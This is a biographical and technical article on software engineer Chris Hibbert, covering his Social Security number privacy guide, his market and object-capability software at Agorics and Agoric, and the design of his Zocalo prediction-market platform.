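# Chris Hibbert: software developer and author of the Zocalo prediction-market platform

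## Chris Hibbert's career and his guide to Social Security number privacy

Chris Hibbert is an American software engineer from Mountain View, California. He wrote Zocalo, an open-source platform for running prediction markets, and a guide to keeping a Social Security number out of other people's files. He revised the guide on the early internet for about ten years, and strangers kept copying it after that. He also built market software for Agorics, Inc. in the 1990s and later for Agoric, which makes a platform for smart contracts (programs that hold assets and enforce the terms of an agreement).

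A prediction market is a market in securities that pay out according to a future event, so traders and onlookers can read the price as a probability. Suppose a security pays one dollar if a certain candidate wins and nothing if she loses. At a price of 60 cents, someone who thinks she has a 75 percent chance expects to make 15 cents on each security he buys, while someone who thinks she has a 40 percent chance would rather sell. Their trades move the price until buying and selling balance, and if that happens at 60 cents, the market's estimate is 60 percent. Gwern borrows a definition in *Prediction Markets* which adds that people set up these markets to get the forecast, and that the payout can also depend on a quantity, such as a company's sales next quarter.

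### Career

The fullest biography of Hibbert is a few lines on an old, undated staff page from Agoric. It lists his past employers as Xerox PARC (Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto), the computer maker Digital Equipment, Google and "several small companies". It lists his fields as email security, financial cryptography, development tools, "highly social mobile games" and privacy. The dates have to come from other documents that carry his name or address, and the early documents are mostly copies of his own privacy guide.

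The earliest source is Hibbert's *Social Security Numbers & Privacy* (1991). In it he describes a disagreement over an insurance form with "my current employer", whom he doesn't name. In *What to do when they ask for your Social Security Number* (1993), he tells the same story about "a previous employer" and asks readers to write to him at Memex, Inc. in Palo Alto. So he changed jobs some time between June 1991 and July 1993.

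Hibbert's Memex address suggests that he worked with programmers from Xanadu, the hypertext project that Ted Nelson conceived in 1960. Nelson planned a worldwide electronic publishing system in which links would not break as they do on the web. By Xanadu's own chronology, its programmers built two major designs between 1979 and 1992 but turned neither into a product. The software company Autodesk, which had owned the project, let it go in August 1992, and a company called Memex hired many of the programmers, including the lead architects Mark Miller and Dean Tribble. This is almost certainly Hibbert's Memex, since the name and period fit and he went on to work with both men.

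That makes him a colleague of the Xanadu people in 1993, but not a Xanadu developer, and no biography or profile of him mentions a role in the project. The Agoric staff page credits Miller as a Xanadu architect, and CoinDesk's *Dean Tribble* gives Tribble a similar credit. Hibbert's entry on the Agoric page doesn't mention Xanadu, though it would have been an obvious place to do so if he had done substantial work on it. Some of Xanadu's later programmers came from Xerox PARC, where Hibbert also worked at some point, but that doesn't show that he worked on Xanadu.

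By January 1995 Hibbert had put a web version of his guide in a directory labelled "agorics/hibbert". The address, given in the header of *What to do when they ask for your Social Security Number* (1995), links him to Agorics by that date.

Patent records cover some of the following years. A patent index lists 21 patents under *Christopher T. Hibbert* of Mountain View. He is very probably the same man, because the town matches and the index lists Miller or Tribble as the inventor for six of the seven patents that Sun Microsystems obtained between June 1997 and December 2000. Three more, on processing electronic documents, went to the Financial Services Technology Consortium between 2000 and 2003 and fit the "financial cryptography" in his biography. The next went to Google in September 2015 and covers calls between client and server programs. Niantic, the company behind Pokémon Go, received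 ten between January 2017 and October 2020, including two on linking real-world activities with a "parallel reality game".

One of the Niantic patents has the same title as the Google one, so Hibbert's work on games probably began at Google. However, patents are issued years after the work, and the company that owns a patent may not have employed the inventor. The list therefore shows the order of his projects fairly well but is unreliable for dating his jobs.

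Hibbert opened his account on SourceForge, the site that hosts Zocalo's code, in May 2003. In a later comment there, he wrote that nobody had updated the software for several years and that it had become more useful as an example of how to write the algorithms than for running a marketplace.

His present role is uncertain. He appears on neither Agoric's *Team* page from March 2026 nor its *Who We Are* page from June 2026. The June page profiles 16 people as "a glimpse" of a staff of about 20, so he could be one of the few employees it omits. Ten of the 16 people on the older staff page, including Hibbert, are missing from the new one, so he may have left. In July 2024 his profile on the code-hosting site GitHub still displayed Agoric's main code repository, but programmers can display a project long after they stop working on it.

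The same profile lists his interests as object-oriented programming, prediction markets and object capabilities. (An object capability is an unforgeable reference that gives its holder both the means and the permission to use an object in a program.) He describes himself as a software engineer, libertarian, puzzler and science fiction reader on *User:Chris Hibbert*, his page on OeisWiki, which is part of an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Both profiles list mydruthers.com as his personal site.

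### The Social Security number guide

The United States government introduced Social Security numbers under a 1935 act, for the social security programme alone, and publicly promised to limit their use strictly. Hibbert's short history describes how their use spread. In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the number in new record systems. The tax service adopted it as a taxpayer number in 1961, and a 1976 law let state and local tax, welfare and driver's licence offices use it to establish identity. By 1991 banks, hospitals, insurers and blood banks were also asking for it, often out of habit.

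Hibbert wrote for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an organisation concerned with the social effects of computing. The oldest surviving version of his guide to Social Security number privacy is dated June 1, 1991, and the hacker magazine Phrack reprinted it that November. He then posted revised versions as a list of frequently asked questions on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The last revision, *What to do when they ask for your Social Security Number*, is dated March 24, 2001.

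Hibbert built the early versions of his guide on a contrast that surprised him: government agencies are fairly easy to deal with, but private businesses are not. Federal law restricts which agencies can demand a Social Security number and requires them to explain the request. No comparable federal law covered businesses, so a customer's main recourse was to refuse to deal with them, and they were just as free to turn the customer away.

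The explanation that agencies owe comes from the Privacy Act of 1974, and Hibbert's account of it changed over the decade. In 1991 he listed three things that any federal, state or local agency has to tell a person when it asks for the number:

- whether giving the number is required or optional
- what law authorises the request
- how the agency will use the number

By 1993 he had added a fourth, the consequences of refusing. In 2001 he distinguished federal agencies from state and local ones. Federal agencies must disclose four things: their authority and whether the answer is mandatory, the principal purposes, the routine uses they publish each year in the Federal Register, and the effects of not answering. State and local agencies must disclose only the original three. The 2001 wording is muddled, since Hibbert first applies all four to every level of government and then shortens the list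 for states and localities. He continued to advise readers to look for the Privacy Act statement on the form and, if there wasn't one, to complain and withhold their number.

The 2001 version is also more useful to someone who refuses to give the number. In 1991 Hibbert had written only that nothing short of federal law could make disclosure mandatory. Ten years later he explained that an agency breaks the law if it denies a person any right, benefit or privilege for withholding the number, unless a federal statute requires the disclosure or the record system already required the number before 1975. In 1993 he had noted that many states' driver's licence forms lacked the required notice and that the states weren't likely to change them until someone sued, though New York had agreed to add the notice after one of his readers wrote a letter.

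In 1991, Hibbert argued that the Social Security number is a bad identifier. So many numbers are in use that a made-up nine-digit number probably belongs to somebody. People also copy numbers down wrongly, and thousands had used the numbers on sample cards that manufacturers put in new wallets. When two people share a number, their records mix, and the innocent one has to prove that an entry is not about him.

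By 1993 Hibbert had turned this into advice for database designers, who kept choosing the number as a key, the field by which a database tells one record from another. Designers think they are getting four qualities, he wrote, and the number has none of them. The fullest version is Hibbert's of 1995:

- *Uniqueness.* The Social Security Administration had several times given an existing number to a second person with the same name and birth date, thinking that the first was asking again.
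- *Universality.* Many foreigners and children have no number, and organisations aren't covered at all.
- *Identification.* Few people ever ask to see the card, and reciting nine digits is little evidence of who is speaking.
- *Security.* The number has no check digit (an extra digit, computed from the others, that exposes a copying mistake), so an error can sit in a database for years.

Hibbert advised designers to make up their own identifiers that weren't nine digits long, so that nobody would mistake them for Social Security numbers.

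In *Risks of Social Security Numbers*, published in October 1995, the computer security writer Simson Garfinkel put the identification problem more sharply. Some organisations use the number for identification, to show which person a record concerns, and others use it for authentication, to check that a caller is that person. Garfinkel pointed out that one number can't do both jobs, because identification spreads it around and authentication requires it to be secret. His health insurer used his number as an account number, while his bank treated it as a secret that only the two of them shared. Anyone who knew a person's address, birth date and number could order that person's credit report through an Equifax telephone line and pick it up from the doorstep. Hibbert had already warned in 1993 about banks that used the number as a PIN, and he quoted Garfinkel's formulation in the 2001 version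 of his guide.

Hibbert's other objection, which he made in every version, is that when many record systems use the same key, it becomes hard to let someone see part of a person's information without giving access to the rest. A clinic, a bank and a university that all file under one number have in effect created a joint file, even if they didn't mean to. This objection is separate from the one about errors, and the two partly conflict. Issuing numbers more carefully and adding a check digit would reduce mix-ups, but would also make linking records easier and more reliable. Hibbert partly acknowledged this tension when he told designers that each of the four qualities "is occasionally a drawback".

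He advised people facing a clerk to leave the box blank and start politely. In 1991 he offered five further steps: going to someone higher up, enlisting your employer, threatening to complain to a consumer affairs bureau, taking your business elsewhere, or, if you have already had the service, ignoring the request and hoping the other side gives up first. By 1993 he had added two more: insisting on seeing a written company policy that requires the number, and asking what it is for and suggesting another way to meet that need. All seven were still in the guide in 2001. I think most readers would agree that the two additions are the best, because they fit his view that the person at the counter usually has no reason for asking beyond an instruction to "get the customers to fill out the form completely".

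Hibbert used his own blood bank as the guide's running example. In 1991 the bank agreed that it had no use for his Social Security number, and by 1993 it had deleted the number from its records. Federal regulators then classified blood banks as manufacturers, subject to corresponding quality controls, and the bank began asking for the number again, with a driver's licence number as the alternative. Hibbert refused to give either. After he donated, the director of quality control came to talk to him and agreed to accept a number that he chose and promised to remember.

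Hibbert became more cautious about giving false numbers. In 1991 he suggested giving one if someone absolutely insisted, and saw no legal penalty as long as the person wasn't trying to commit fraud or get something from a government agency. In 1993 he warned of penalties for anyone who expects to gain a benefit, and cited an appeals court ruling against the use of a false number on a driver's licence application. The 2001 text doesn't include the suggestion. In it, he repeats his earlier advice to leave the card at home and to check your Social Security earnings record for someone else's wages. He also advises checking your credit report, which would show a thief's applications for credit.

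Nobody counted the guide's readers, but there is some evidence of how it circulated. MIT handed out the 1995 version in 6.033, its course on computer systems. Garfinkel's column, which appeared in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, referred readers to Hibbert's list at the end. An MIT server was still posting the 2001 text to seven newsgroups in May 2004. In October 2009 a blogger republished Hibbert's *What to do when they ask for your Social Security Number?* from another website, with an opening that Hibbert had dropped by 2001, so at least some later readers got an outdated version.

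## Market and capability software at Agorics and Agoric

Hibbert worked on market software at two companies, Agorics and Agoric. Dean Tribble founded Agorics, Inc. in the 1990s and was its chief technology officer. Microsoft later acquired it. Agoric is a separate, later company, with Tribble as chief executive and Mark Miller as chief scientist. Its staff page also lists Bill Tulloh, who co-founded the Agorics Project at George Mason University, which studied markets and computation. All three names come from *agora*, the Greek word for a marketplace.

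### Agoric computing

Agoric computing is the use of markets among programs to allocate computing resources such as processor time, storage and bandwidth. Miller and the engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea in three 1988 papers, which Agoric still presents as foundational. *Markets and Computation*, one of the three, describes a system in which a program's user ultimately pays all its costs, directly or through other programs. If the user also owns the machines, the money returns to the user. The market then uses computing time and earns nothing, so it is worth having only if the prices help programs make better decisions.

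Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering*, proposed auctioning each slice of a processor's time to the highest bidder, who would pay the second-highest bid. If winners paid their own bids, each program would try to guess its rivals' bids and offer slightly more, and the guessing would help nobody. Under the second-price rule, a program can bid what the slice is worth to it.

A program can't raise its bid unless it is running, and it can't run until it wins the auction, so a program that bid too low could wait forever. Drexler and Miller therefore made bids rise automatically. If a program's bid starts at zero and rises by two units a second, it reaches 20 after ten seconds. The program will eventually get its turn unless the price of processor time rises without limit. If every program starts at zero and rises at the same rate, the one that has waited longest always wins, so the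 programs take turns.

They treated storage as rented space. A program pays rent out of what other programs pay to use it, and if it can't pay, the landlord evicts it. This would clear out a kind of garbage that is otherwise hard to detect: a ring of objects on different companies' machines, each referring to the next, that nothing outside the ring uses. Each object looks useful because another refers to it, but the ring has no income from outside, so it eventually can't pay its rent.

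Running these auctions also adds overhead. Drexler and Miller didn't recommend explicit rents for very small objects, and they left open how large a program has to be for the bookkeeping to be worthwhile.

### The bandwidth auction

Hibbert helped apply these ideas to networks in "An Automated Auction in ATM Network Bandwidth", a chapter he wrote with Miller, David Krieger, Norman Hardy and Tribble in Scott Clearwater's 1996 collection *Market-Based Control*. ATM (asynchronous transfer mode) networks carry data in small cells of equal size.

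All of them except Krieger had applied in April 1995 for a patent on a bandwidth auction, which Sun Microsystems received as Miller, Tribble and colleagues' *Diverse goods arbitration system and method for allocating resources in a distributed computer system* (1997). The patent doesn't mention ATM, but given the people, dates and subject, it probably covers the same auction or a closely related one.

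The inventors began by objecting that Ethernet, the standard office network, gave users bandwidth in proportion to how much they asked for and how often. A megabyte could carry a large company's email for a day, or a single frame of high-resolution video that the viewer wouldn't miss. Yet video users could slow the email down, because the network couldn't account for the difference in value. Adding capacity wouldn't solve this, since it would attract more video.

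Selling each link in the network separately wouldn't work either. A film that has to cross three links needs the same bandwidth on all of them, and a viewer who wins two auctions and loses the third has bought nothing of use. Miller and colleagues therefore had users bid for whole routes:

1. Each user sends a program called the arbiter a list of alternative requests, with a price for each.
2. The arbiter looks at combinations that include at most one request from each user, and throws out any that would overload a link.
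3. It picks the remaining combination with the highest total price and grants those requests in full. Users with no request in that combination get nothing and pay nothing.
4. It works out what each winner owes and allocates the bandwidth for a short period, such as half a second. It runs the auction again only if the bids or the network have changed.

In the patent's worked example, three users are bidding, and every link can carry 10 units. B and D both need one of the links, and B and G both need another.

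| User | Purpose | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| B | Video | 8 units for a price of 7, or 3 units for 2 |
| D | Video | 6 units for 4, or 3 units for 2 |
| G | Email or file transfer | 1 unit for 3 |

B's better video doesn't fit with either of D's requests, since even 8 and 3 make 11. The best combination that fits is B's better video and G's email, for a total of 10. The next best is B's poorer video, D's better video and G's email, for a total of 9. So B and G win, and D gets nothing.

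Each winner pays for what the other users lose by its taking part:

*charge = best total without the winner − (winning total − the winner's own bid)*

Without B, the arbiter would have served D and G, for a total of 7. With B, the other users get only G's 3, so B pays 7 − (10 − 7) = 4. Without G, B would still have won with its bid of 7, so G displaces nobody and pays 7 − (10 − 3) = 0.

Economists call this design a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Its attraction is that bidders cannot gain by bidding dishonestly. Suppose the two video qualities are worth 7 and 2 to B. If B bids honestly, it pays 4 for the better video and comes out 3 ahead. If B offers 6.50 for the better video, it still wins and still pays 4. If B offers only 5, the arbiter switches to the combination worth 9, and B gets the poorer video for nothing and comes out only 2 ahead.

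The auction may raise little money, which might bother whoever pays for the cables. G offered 3 and paid nothing, although its email was worth far more per unit than anyone's video. Miller and colleagues accepted this because they wanted bandwidth to go where users declared the highest value for it, rather than to maximise the seller's revenue.

The amount of computation is a more serious problem. Three users produce only 18 combinations in the example, but 20 users with three options each would produce about 3.5 billion. To work out the charges, the arbiter also has to repeat the search without each winner in turn, and it may have only half a second. Miller and colleagues suggested that the arbiter could skip any combination that asks for even more than one that has already overloaded a link, or start with the most valuable combination and stop at the first that fits. They also allowed it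 to search only some of the combinations, but it may then miss the best one, and honest bidding may no longer be the best policy.

The patent describes no trial of the auction. Hibbert's *Zocalo* (2005), a proposal for an open-source market toolkit, lists the chapter among his earlier work on auction systems that "supported dynamic markets in network bandwidth". This suggests a working version existed, but Hibbert gives no results.

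Hibbert also mentions systems that charged for the use of a high-end colour printer and metered access to a network jukebox. He cites three sources for all this work together: the 1996 chapter, a 1995 report on projects at Sun's research laboratory, and WebMart, an electronic contract system. He doesn't explain which system did what. Agoric credits Tribble with designing WebMart for the Sun laboratory while he was at Agorics. Hibbert calls the systems his own previous work, so he very likely wrote some of the code, but nothing shows which parts.

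The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit where Tribble is a director, says in its profile of him that he developed an electronic cheque project at Agorics for the Financial Services Technology Consortium. Hibbert's three later patents for the consortium could well have come out of the same project.

### Object capabilities and smart contracts

Programs that trade with each other need a safe way to hold and transfer money. On an ordinary computer, a program usually runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, so a game can read that person's letters. In an object-capability system, a program can use only the objects it has references to, and it can get a reference only by creating the object or by receiving the reference from something that already has it.

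Suppose Alice keeps 500 dollars in a savings purse and 20 in a petty-cash purse, and gives a shopping program a reference to the petty cash. The program can spend up to 20 dollars. It can't touch her savings, even if its author knows the savings purse exists, because spending from a purse requires a reference to it. The program can still waste the 20 dollars or pass the reference to another program, so Alice limits her risk by choosing how much to put in the petty-cash purse.

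A smart contract uses the same kind of control to hold assets for people who don't trust each other. Miller, Chip Morningstar and Bill Frantz argued for building contracts this way in *Capability-based Financial Instruments* (2000). They worried that every new kind of contract would otherwise need its own cryptographic protocol, which would be too difficult and expensive to design each time. They compared capabilities to logic gates, which let engineers design digital circuits without thinking about the analogue electronics underneath. In their system, E, a programmer could build a contract from capabilities while E handled the cryptography.

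Their example was a covered call option, a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price until a deadline. "Covered" means the seller already has the shares. In a simple version, the seller hands the shares to the contract at the start and the buyer pays for the option. If the buyer wants the shares, the contract checks that the deadline hasn't passed and the payment is large enough, then gives the shares to the buyer and the money to the seller. If the deadline passes first, the shares go back to the seller. Neither side can cheat by refusing to deliver, because the contract holds the shares throughout.

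Whoever controls the computer that runs the contract could tamper with it. Blockchains are one way to address this risk. Van Cutsem (2024) described a blockchain as thousands of untrustworthy computers that together act as one trustworthy computer, in a talk that borrows the earlier paper's title, *Capability-based financial instruments*. Agoric's platform runs contracts of this sort, written in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages.

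### Hibbert's code and documentation for Agoric

Hibbert's name isn't on any of the papers in Agoric's index, and his contributions to the company were mostly code. The most detailed account of them is an Exceeds AI profile covering October 2024 to April 2025. The profile was generated automatically, so its praise for his "robust" upgrades means little, but it lists specific changes month by month and is a reasonable guide to what he worked on. It suggests that he was still writing code for Agoric in the spring of 2025.

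Much of that work concerned replacing a contract's code while the contract is running. A contract may be holding people's money, and they could lose it if the record of who owns what disappeared with the old code. Agoric's solution is durable objects, whose data the platform stores so that the new version of the contract can use it. In November 2024 Hibbert added a page to Agoric's documentation that collects the details of durable contracts.

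The page covers three functions for making such objects. One makes a single object, another makes any number of the same kind, and `zone.exoClassKit()` makes a group of objects that share the same data. Such a group is especially useful with capabilities. For example, a programmer could give a purse one object for deposits and another for withdrawals, then hand only the first to a customer, who could then add money but not remove it.

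Hibbert also worked on contract governance, which lets a group of voters change a running contract's settings, such as a fee. Between October 2024 and January 2025 he made those settings easier to inspect and worked on making upgrades of governed contracts more reliable. Reliability matters because an upgrade that lost the voters' decisions would make the vote pointless.

In early 2025 he began working on Fast USDC, Agoric's service for moving USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, between blockchains. The service could already send tokens directly or through IBC, a protocol for passing messages between blockchains. In April, Hibbert added a third route, the Cross-Chain Transfer Protocol, which destroys tokens on one blockchain and creates the same number on another. He also added transfers to accounts on Noble, a blockchain that issues USDC, with tests for failed transfers. These tests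 matter because a transfer can fail after the tokens leave one account but before they reach the next, and the contract must then track who owns them.

The same month he changed the software to identify accounts using CAIP-10, a standard format that puts the name of the blockchain in front of the address. The same address can exist on several blockchains, so without the name a program could send money to the wrong chain.

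## How the Zocalo prediction-market software works

### The 2005 proposal

In February 2005 Hibbert proposed that CommerceNet, a non-profit that was starting a research laboratory for electronic commerce, pay for an open-source market toolkit. He called it Zocalo, after the Mexican term for a town's public square. CommerceNet hired him to write it. He had already been working on the code at his own expense.

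Hibbert thought prediction markets were spreading slowly partly because developers had no shared platform to build on. Economists had programs for market experiments, but these only reported the results of abstract trades and couldn't handle anything of real value. Companies that sold prediction-market services kept their code secret and seldom changed it for what an academic could pay. So developers wrote their own code for accounts and orders for each new project, and Hibbert suspected this left them no time for the better market designs researchers had already published.

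He planned to serve experimental economists first, because flaws in new software matter less in a laboratory. He would then serve firms running internal markets for their employees, and finally public markets, eventually for real money. American gambling laws were an obstacle to public markets, and because they differed from state to state, even researching them was expensive.

The design's bottom layer had four kinds of object: the resources that people traded, their owners, their orders, and the market institutions that turned orders into trades. Each kind interacted with the others only through a fixed interface. An order book (the list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices) could handle any resource that could change hands, whether it was a bet on an election or a permit to pollute. A programmer could therefore replace one market institution with another without changing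 the accounts. For example, a call market, which collects orders and fills them together, could replace a continuous double auction, in which a trade occurs whenever two offers match. Hibbert also kept the user interface separate from the market code so that trading programs could use the same market as people.

The first version was to be much smaller than this design. It would have currency, accounts, claims with two outcomes, a continuous double auction and a log of every event for later analysis. A claim is the question on which a market trades, with its possible outcomes and a date for judging it. Market makers and claims with more than two outcomes would come later, although one of Hibbert's two earlier prototypes had already combined an order book with an automated market maker.

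### Trading in paired coupons

A two-outcome claim in Zocalo has two coupons. The Yes coupon pays $1 if the event happens, and the No coupon pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so a pair is always worth $1.

Nobody holds any coupons at the start. In *Zocalo and Prediction Markets Design*, his slides for a December conference, Hibbert (2005) had the market's bank sell a pair of coupons, one for Yes and one for No, whenever opposing bids total $1. Suppose Ann bids 60 cents for Yes and Bob bids 35 cents for No. These total 95 cents, so both bids wait in the order book. If Bob raises his bid to 40 cents, the bank takes the dollar and gives Ann a Yes coupon and Bob a No coupon. At judging, it pays the dollar to whoever holds the correct coupon. The bank can't lose money, because it already holds the dollar. If the price of Yes rises to 70 cents before judging, Ann can sell her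 coupon for a 10-cent profit.

Bob could have made the same bet by selling Yes short. He would have received 60 cents at once and owed $1 if the event happened, which would have left him 60 cents ahead or 40 cents behind, the same as buying No for 40 cents.

Hibbert preferred coupons because they let both sides of a bet buy something, so nobody has to sell short. In a December 2005 article for CommerceNet, he pointed out that investors are right to be wary of shorting a company's stock, since the stock can keep rising and there is no limit to what they can lose. A prediction market caps the loss, but he expected the wariness to carry over and make traders slower to bet against an outcome than for it.

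Other exchanges handled bets against an outcome differently. On the Iowa Electronic Markets, a trader bought a whole set of coupons for $1 and sold the one she didn't want, which took an extra step on a separate screen. TradeSports, an Irish betting exchange, used short selling, so its customers' balances went up when they sold. Hibbert conceded that this was probably a good trade-off for TradeSports, since people needed some encouragement to bet against things.

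In early 2007, Hibbert cross-posted an article, *Market Makers for Multi-Outcome Markets*, to the prediction-market blog Midas Oracle. In the comments, the researcher David Pennock made a simpler argument for coupons. He said that an exchange that allows short selling has to make sure the seller can cover the loss, so it might as well collect the maximum loss at the start. Hibbert agreed that buying was more natural, but he still added short selling to Zocalo in 2009 for one kind of laboratory experiment.

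### Claims with several outcomes

Order books depend on traders leaving orders in them, but many won't because a standing order is risky. If news arrives before the trader withdraws the order, someone else will take the outdated price. Hibbert cited estimates that 80 percent of traders seldom or never leave standing orders. With few orders in the book, the gap between the best bid and the best offer widens, and anyone who wants to trade immediately has to pay for it.

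The problem is worse for a claim with many outcomes, such as an election with five candidates, because most exchanges ran a separate double auction for each outcome. In his December 2005 talk, Hibbert proposed combining them into one market.

Suppose a claim has three outcomes, and the best bids are $0.40 for A, $0.35 for B and $0.20 for C, a total of $0.95. If someone bids $0.45 for A, that bid and the existing bids for B and C total $1, so the bank can sell a full set and give each of the three bidders a coupon. The market can therefore list A for sale at $0.45 even if nobody has offered to sell it. It can likewise list B at $0.40 and C at $0.25. The number of A coupons available at $0.45 is the smaller of the quantities that the bidders for B and C want.

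Selling works in reverse. Suppose the lowest offers to sell are 0.42 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.24 for C, a total of 1.03. If someone offers to sell A for 0.39, the total falls to $1. If the three sellers already hold coupons, the bank can buy a full set from them for $1. If they don't, each is betting against an outcome, and the bank can sell them coupons for not-A, not-B and not-C at 0.61, 0.63 and 0.76. Those prices add up to $2, and two of the three coupons will pay $1 each, so the bank again breaks even. The market can therefore display 0.39 as a price at which a trader can sell A, which helps if the best direct bid is lower.

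Hibbert found cases of this on existing exchanges. In one market, the bids already added up to $1, but the exchange failed to make a trade of 17 shares. In another, with prices out of 100, raising the bid for the Tories by 2.6 points to 27.1 would have completed a set, but the exchange didn't show that price.

Arbitrageurs, who profit from inconsistent prices, can do only part of this job because they can trade only against orders in the book. If standing bids total $1.02, an arbitrageur can buy a set for $1, sell the pieces and keep two cents. But a buyer who would pay $0.45 for A and never leaves standing orders will see no offer at that price and go away, without the arbitrageur learning of her interest. Hibbert's argument seems right for markets where most people only accept displayed prices, and his approach requires little of the exchange. Bayesian Investor's *Prediction Markets Summit*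 (2005), a blogger's account of the talk, called it "a modest software change".

Even so, he doesn't seem to have made the change in Zocalo. In July 2006 he wrote on CommerceNet's blog that he still expected to build it. Zocalo's online documentation describes multi-outcome markets as having only a market maker and no order book. That documentation probably dates from the end of 2009 or later, since other pages use number types he introduced around then.

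### The automated market maker

An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price, so a trader needs no human counterparty. Zocalo's market maker uses the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson set out in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003).

Scoring rules began as a way to get honest forecasts from one person at a time. The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and her best strategy is to report what she believes. Hanson's version lets traders take turns changing a shared forecast. Each trader gains or loses the difference between the new forecast's score and the old one's, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last.

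For a market in coupons, let *q<sub>i</sub>* be the number of coupons the market maker has sold on outcome *i*, and let *b* be a constant that the sponsor chooses. The rule uses a cost function:

*C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(q<sub>i</sub>/b))*

A trader pays the difference between *C* after the purchase and *C* before it. The price of a very small purchase of outcome *i* is

*p<sub>i</sub> = exp(q<sub>i</sub>/b) / Σ exp(q<sub>j</sub>/b)*

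These prices always add up to 1, so traders can read them as probabilities.

In a market with two outcomes at even odds and *b* = 100, *C* starts at 100 ln 2, or about 69.3. A trader who buys 50 Yes coupons raises *C* to about 97.4 and pays the difference, about $28.09. The purchase moves the price of Yes from 0.50 to about 0.62. The next 50 coupons cost about $33.92 and raise the price to about 0.73.

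The sponsor's loss is limited to the starting value of *C*, which is *b* ln *n* for *n* outcomes at even odds. If outcome *i* wins, the market maker owes *q<sub>i</sub>* dollars and has collected *C(q)* minus that starting value. *C(q)* is always larger than *q<sub>i</sub>* because the sum inside the logarithm includes exp(*q<sub>i</sub>/b*) and other positive terms, so the loss is always less than the starting value. In the example, the limit is about $69.30, however many coupons people buy.

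Hibbert wrote the same rule in terms of prices. To move the price of Yes from *p* to *p′*, a trader pays *b* ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p′*)). If Yes wins, her profit is *b* ln(*p′*/*p*), so the market maker gives her coupons equal to her payment plus that profit. For the move from 0.50 to 0.62, she pays about 28.09 and stands to gain about 21.91, which add up to the 50 coupons. *Class MarketMaker*, the documentation for this part of Zocalo's code, also describes the rule this way.

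The sponsor has to choose *b* before knowing how many people will trade. With *b* = 10, the most it can lose is about $6.93, but the same 50 coupons would push the price from 0.50 to above 0.99. The price stays near 0.50 if *b* is too large for a market with few traders, even when they all think it should move, and jumps around if *b* is too small for a busy market. Zocalo's code calculates *b* from the sponsor's budget.

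With more than two outcomes, a purchase of one coupon lowers the other prices in proportion, which can give the wrong prices when the outcomes depend on one another. In the comments on Hibbert's Midas Oracle article, Michael Giberson gave the example of a four-team knockout in which A plays B, C plays D, and the winners meet in the final. Pennock noted that if all four teams start at 1/4 and traders then bet heavily against B, the market maker moves A, C and D to 1/3 each. But B's defeat would put A in the final, so about 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for C and D makes more sense. Traders can correct this with further purchases. Pennock suggested redefining the outcomes as particular finals, such as "A beats C", but that needs eight outcomes for four teams and more than 2,000 for the American college basketball tournament. Hibbert thought a combinatorial market, which lets people bet on combinations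 of events, was better for all but the smallest cases.

Alex Forshaw, a commenter on the same article, objected that real exchanges don't use automated market makers because liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price much, isn't free. He thought an exchange that took on the liability itself would be suicidal. Hibbert accepted that someone has to pay, but answered that a company that wants a forecast may find it worth the subsidy, and that play money costs next to nothing. This is a reasonable defence of the rule for the internal markets he had in mind, but it is of little use to an exchange that depends on its traders' fees for income.

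### Joining the market maker to the order book

Hibbert wanted a single market to have both a market maker, which is most useful when few people are trading, and an order book, which is most useful when many are. He intended the order book to take over more of the trading as the market grew. In early 2003, he and Hanson worked out how to combine the two, and Hibbert described the method in an April 2006 article for CommerceNet.

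The market maker trades freely as long as its price stays between the highest bid and the lowest offer in the book. When a new order would push the price past either, the market maker trades first, up to the price of the best standing order. The standing order then fills, and if the new order hasn't reached its limit, the process repeats.

Suppose *b* is 100, the market maker's price for Yes is 0.50, and someone has left an offer to sell 20 Yes coupons at 0.55. A buyer now wants as many as she can get at prices up to 0.60:

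1. The market maker sells her about 20.07 coupons for $10.54, which raises its price to 0.55.
2. She buys the 20 coupons in the book at 0.55, for $11.
3. The market maker sells her another 20.48 or so for $11.78, and its price reaches her limit of 0.60.

She gets about 60.5 coupons. With the order book alone she would have got 20, and with the market maker alone about 40.5.

The market maker has to be part of the market for this to work. Hibbert warned that a separate trading program following the same rule couldn't limit its losses, because other people's orders might get ahead of it in the queue. The method also produces fractions of a coupon, and in 2006 he knew of no way to keep prices continuous if traders insisted on whole ones. He must have found a workable arrangement later, since the code eventually had a whole-share option.

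Every two-outcome market in Zocalo has an order book, and the person who creates the market decides whether to add a market maker. Zocalo's *Class Market* describes every market this way, but multi-outcome markets have only a market maker. Combining an order book with a market maker is harder for complicated claims. *Integrating Market Makers, Limit Orders, and Continuous Trade in Prediction Markets*, a 2015 paper, proves that under very general conditions no sequence of trades can both keep every order close to its price limit and reach an efficient result.

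### Releases and users

Hibbert published the first version in July 2005 and wrote on CommerceNet's blog that he had built it for one experiment at George Mason University. Economists there were using it by autumn and kept running new experiments with it. A December release let experimenters carry traders' earnings from one round to the next, and people downloaded it about 50 times before he announced it. So he reached the first of his three groups within a year, although George Mason is the only laboratory he named as a user.

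Firms needed markets that could run for months, so in spring 2006 Hibbert added a database to preserve accounts and orders when the software restarted. He also added price charts. By the middle of the year, Zocalo had passwords, payouts for finished claims and a Windows version. Hibbert called the version with passwords the first one worth showing to colleagues, apart from the versions for economists.

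By then some of the most likely customers had their own software. At the December 2005 conference, Google's speaker described an internal market that the company had written from scratch, and Microsoft was running one with a market maker and no standing orders. Microsoft's Todd Proebsting said he had avoided looking at Hanson's code because it came without a licence. Zocalo would have avoided that problem because its MIT licence lets anyone use and change the code, but it couldn't yet run a long-lived market.

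CommerceNet's funding was also ending. Hibbert planned to work on Zocalo full-time for the rest of 2006 and then support himself partly by consulting. He expected to run a couple of private trials and hoped to put up a public site. No firm is known to have used Zocalo for its own decisions.

There is also no sign of a public real-money market, Hibbert's third stage. The closest thing to public interest came from the Long Now Foundation, which runs Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers. Gerson (2007) wrote in *Open Source Bets* that the foundation was watching Zocalo closely because it was considering making its own software open-source too.

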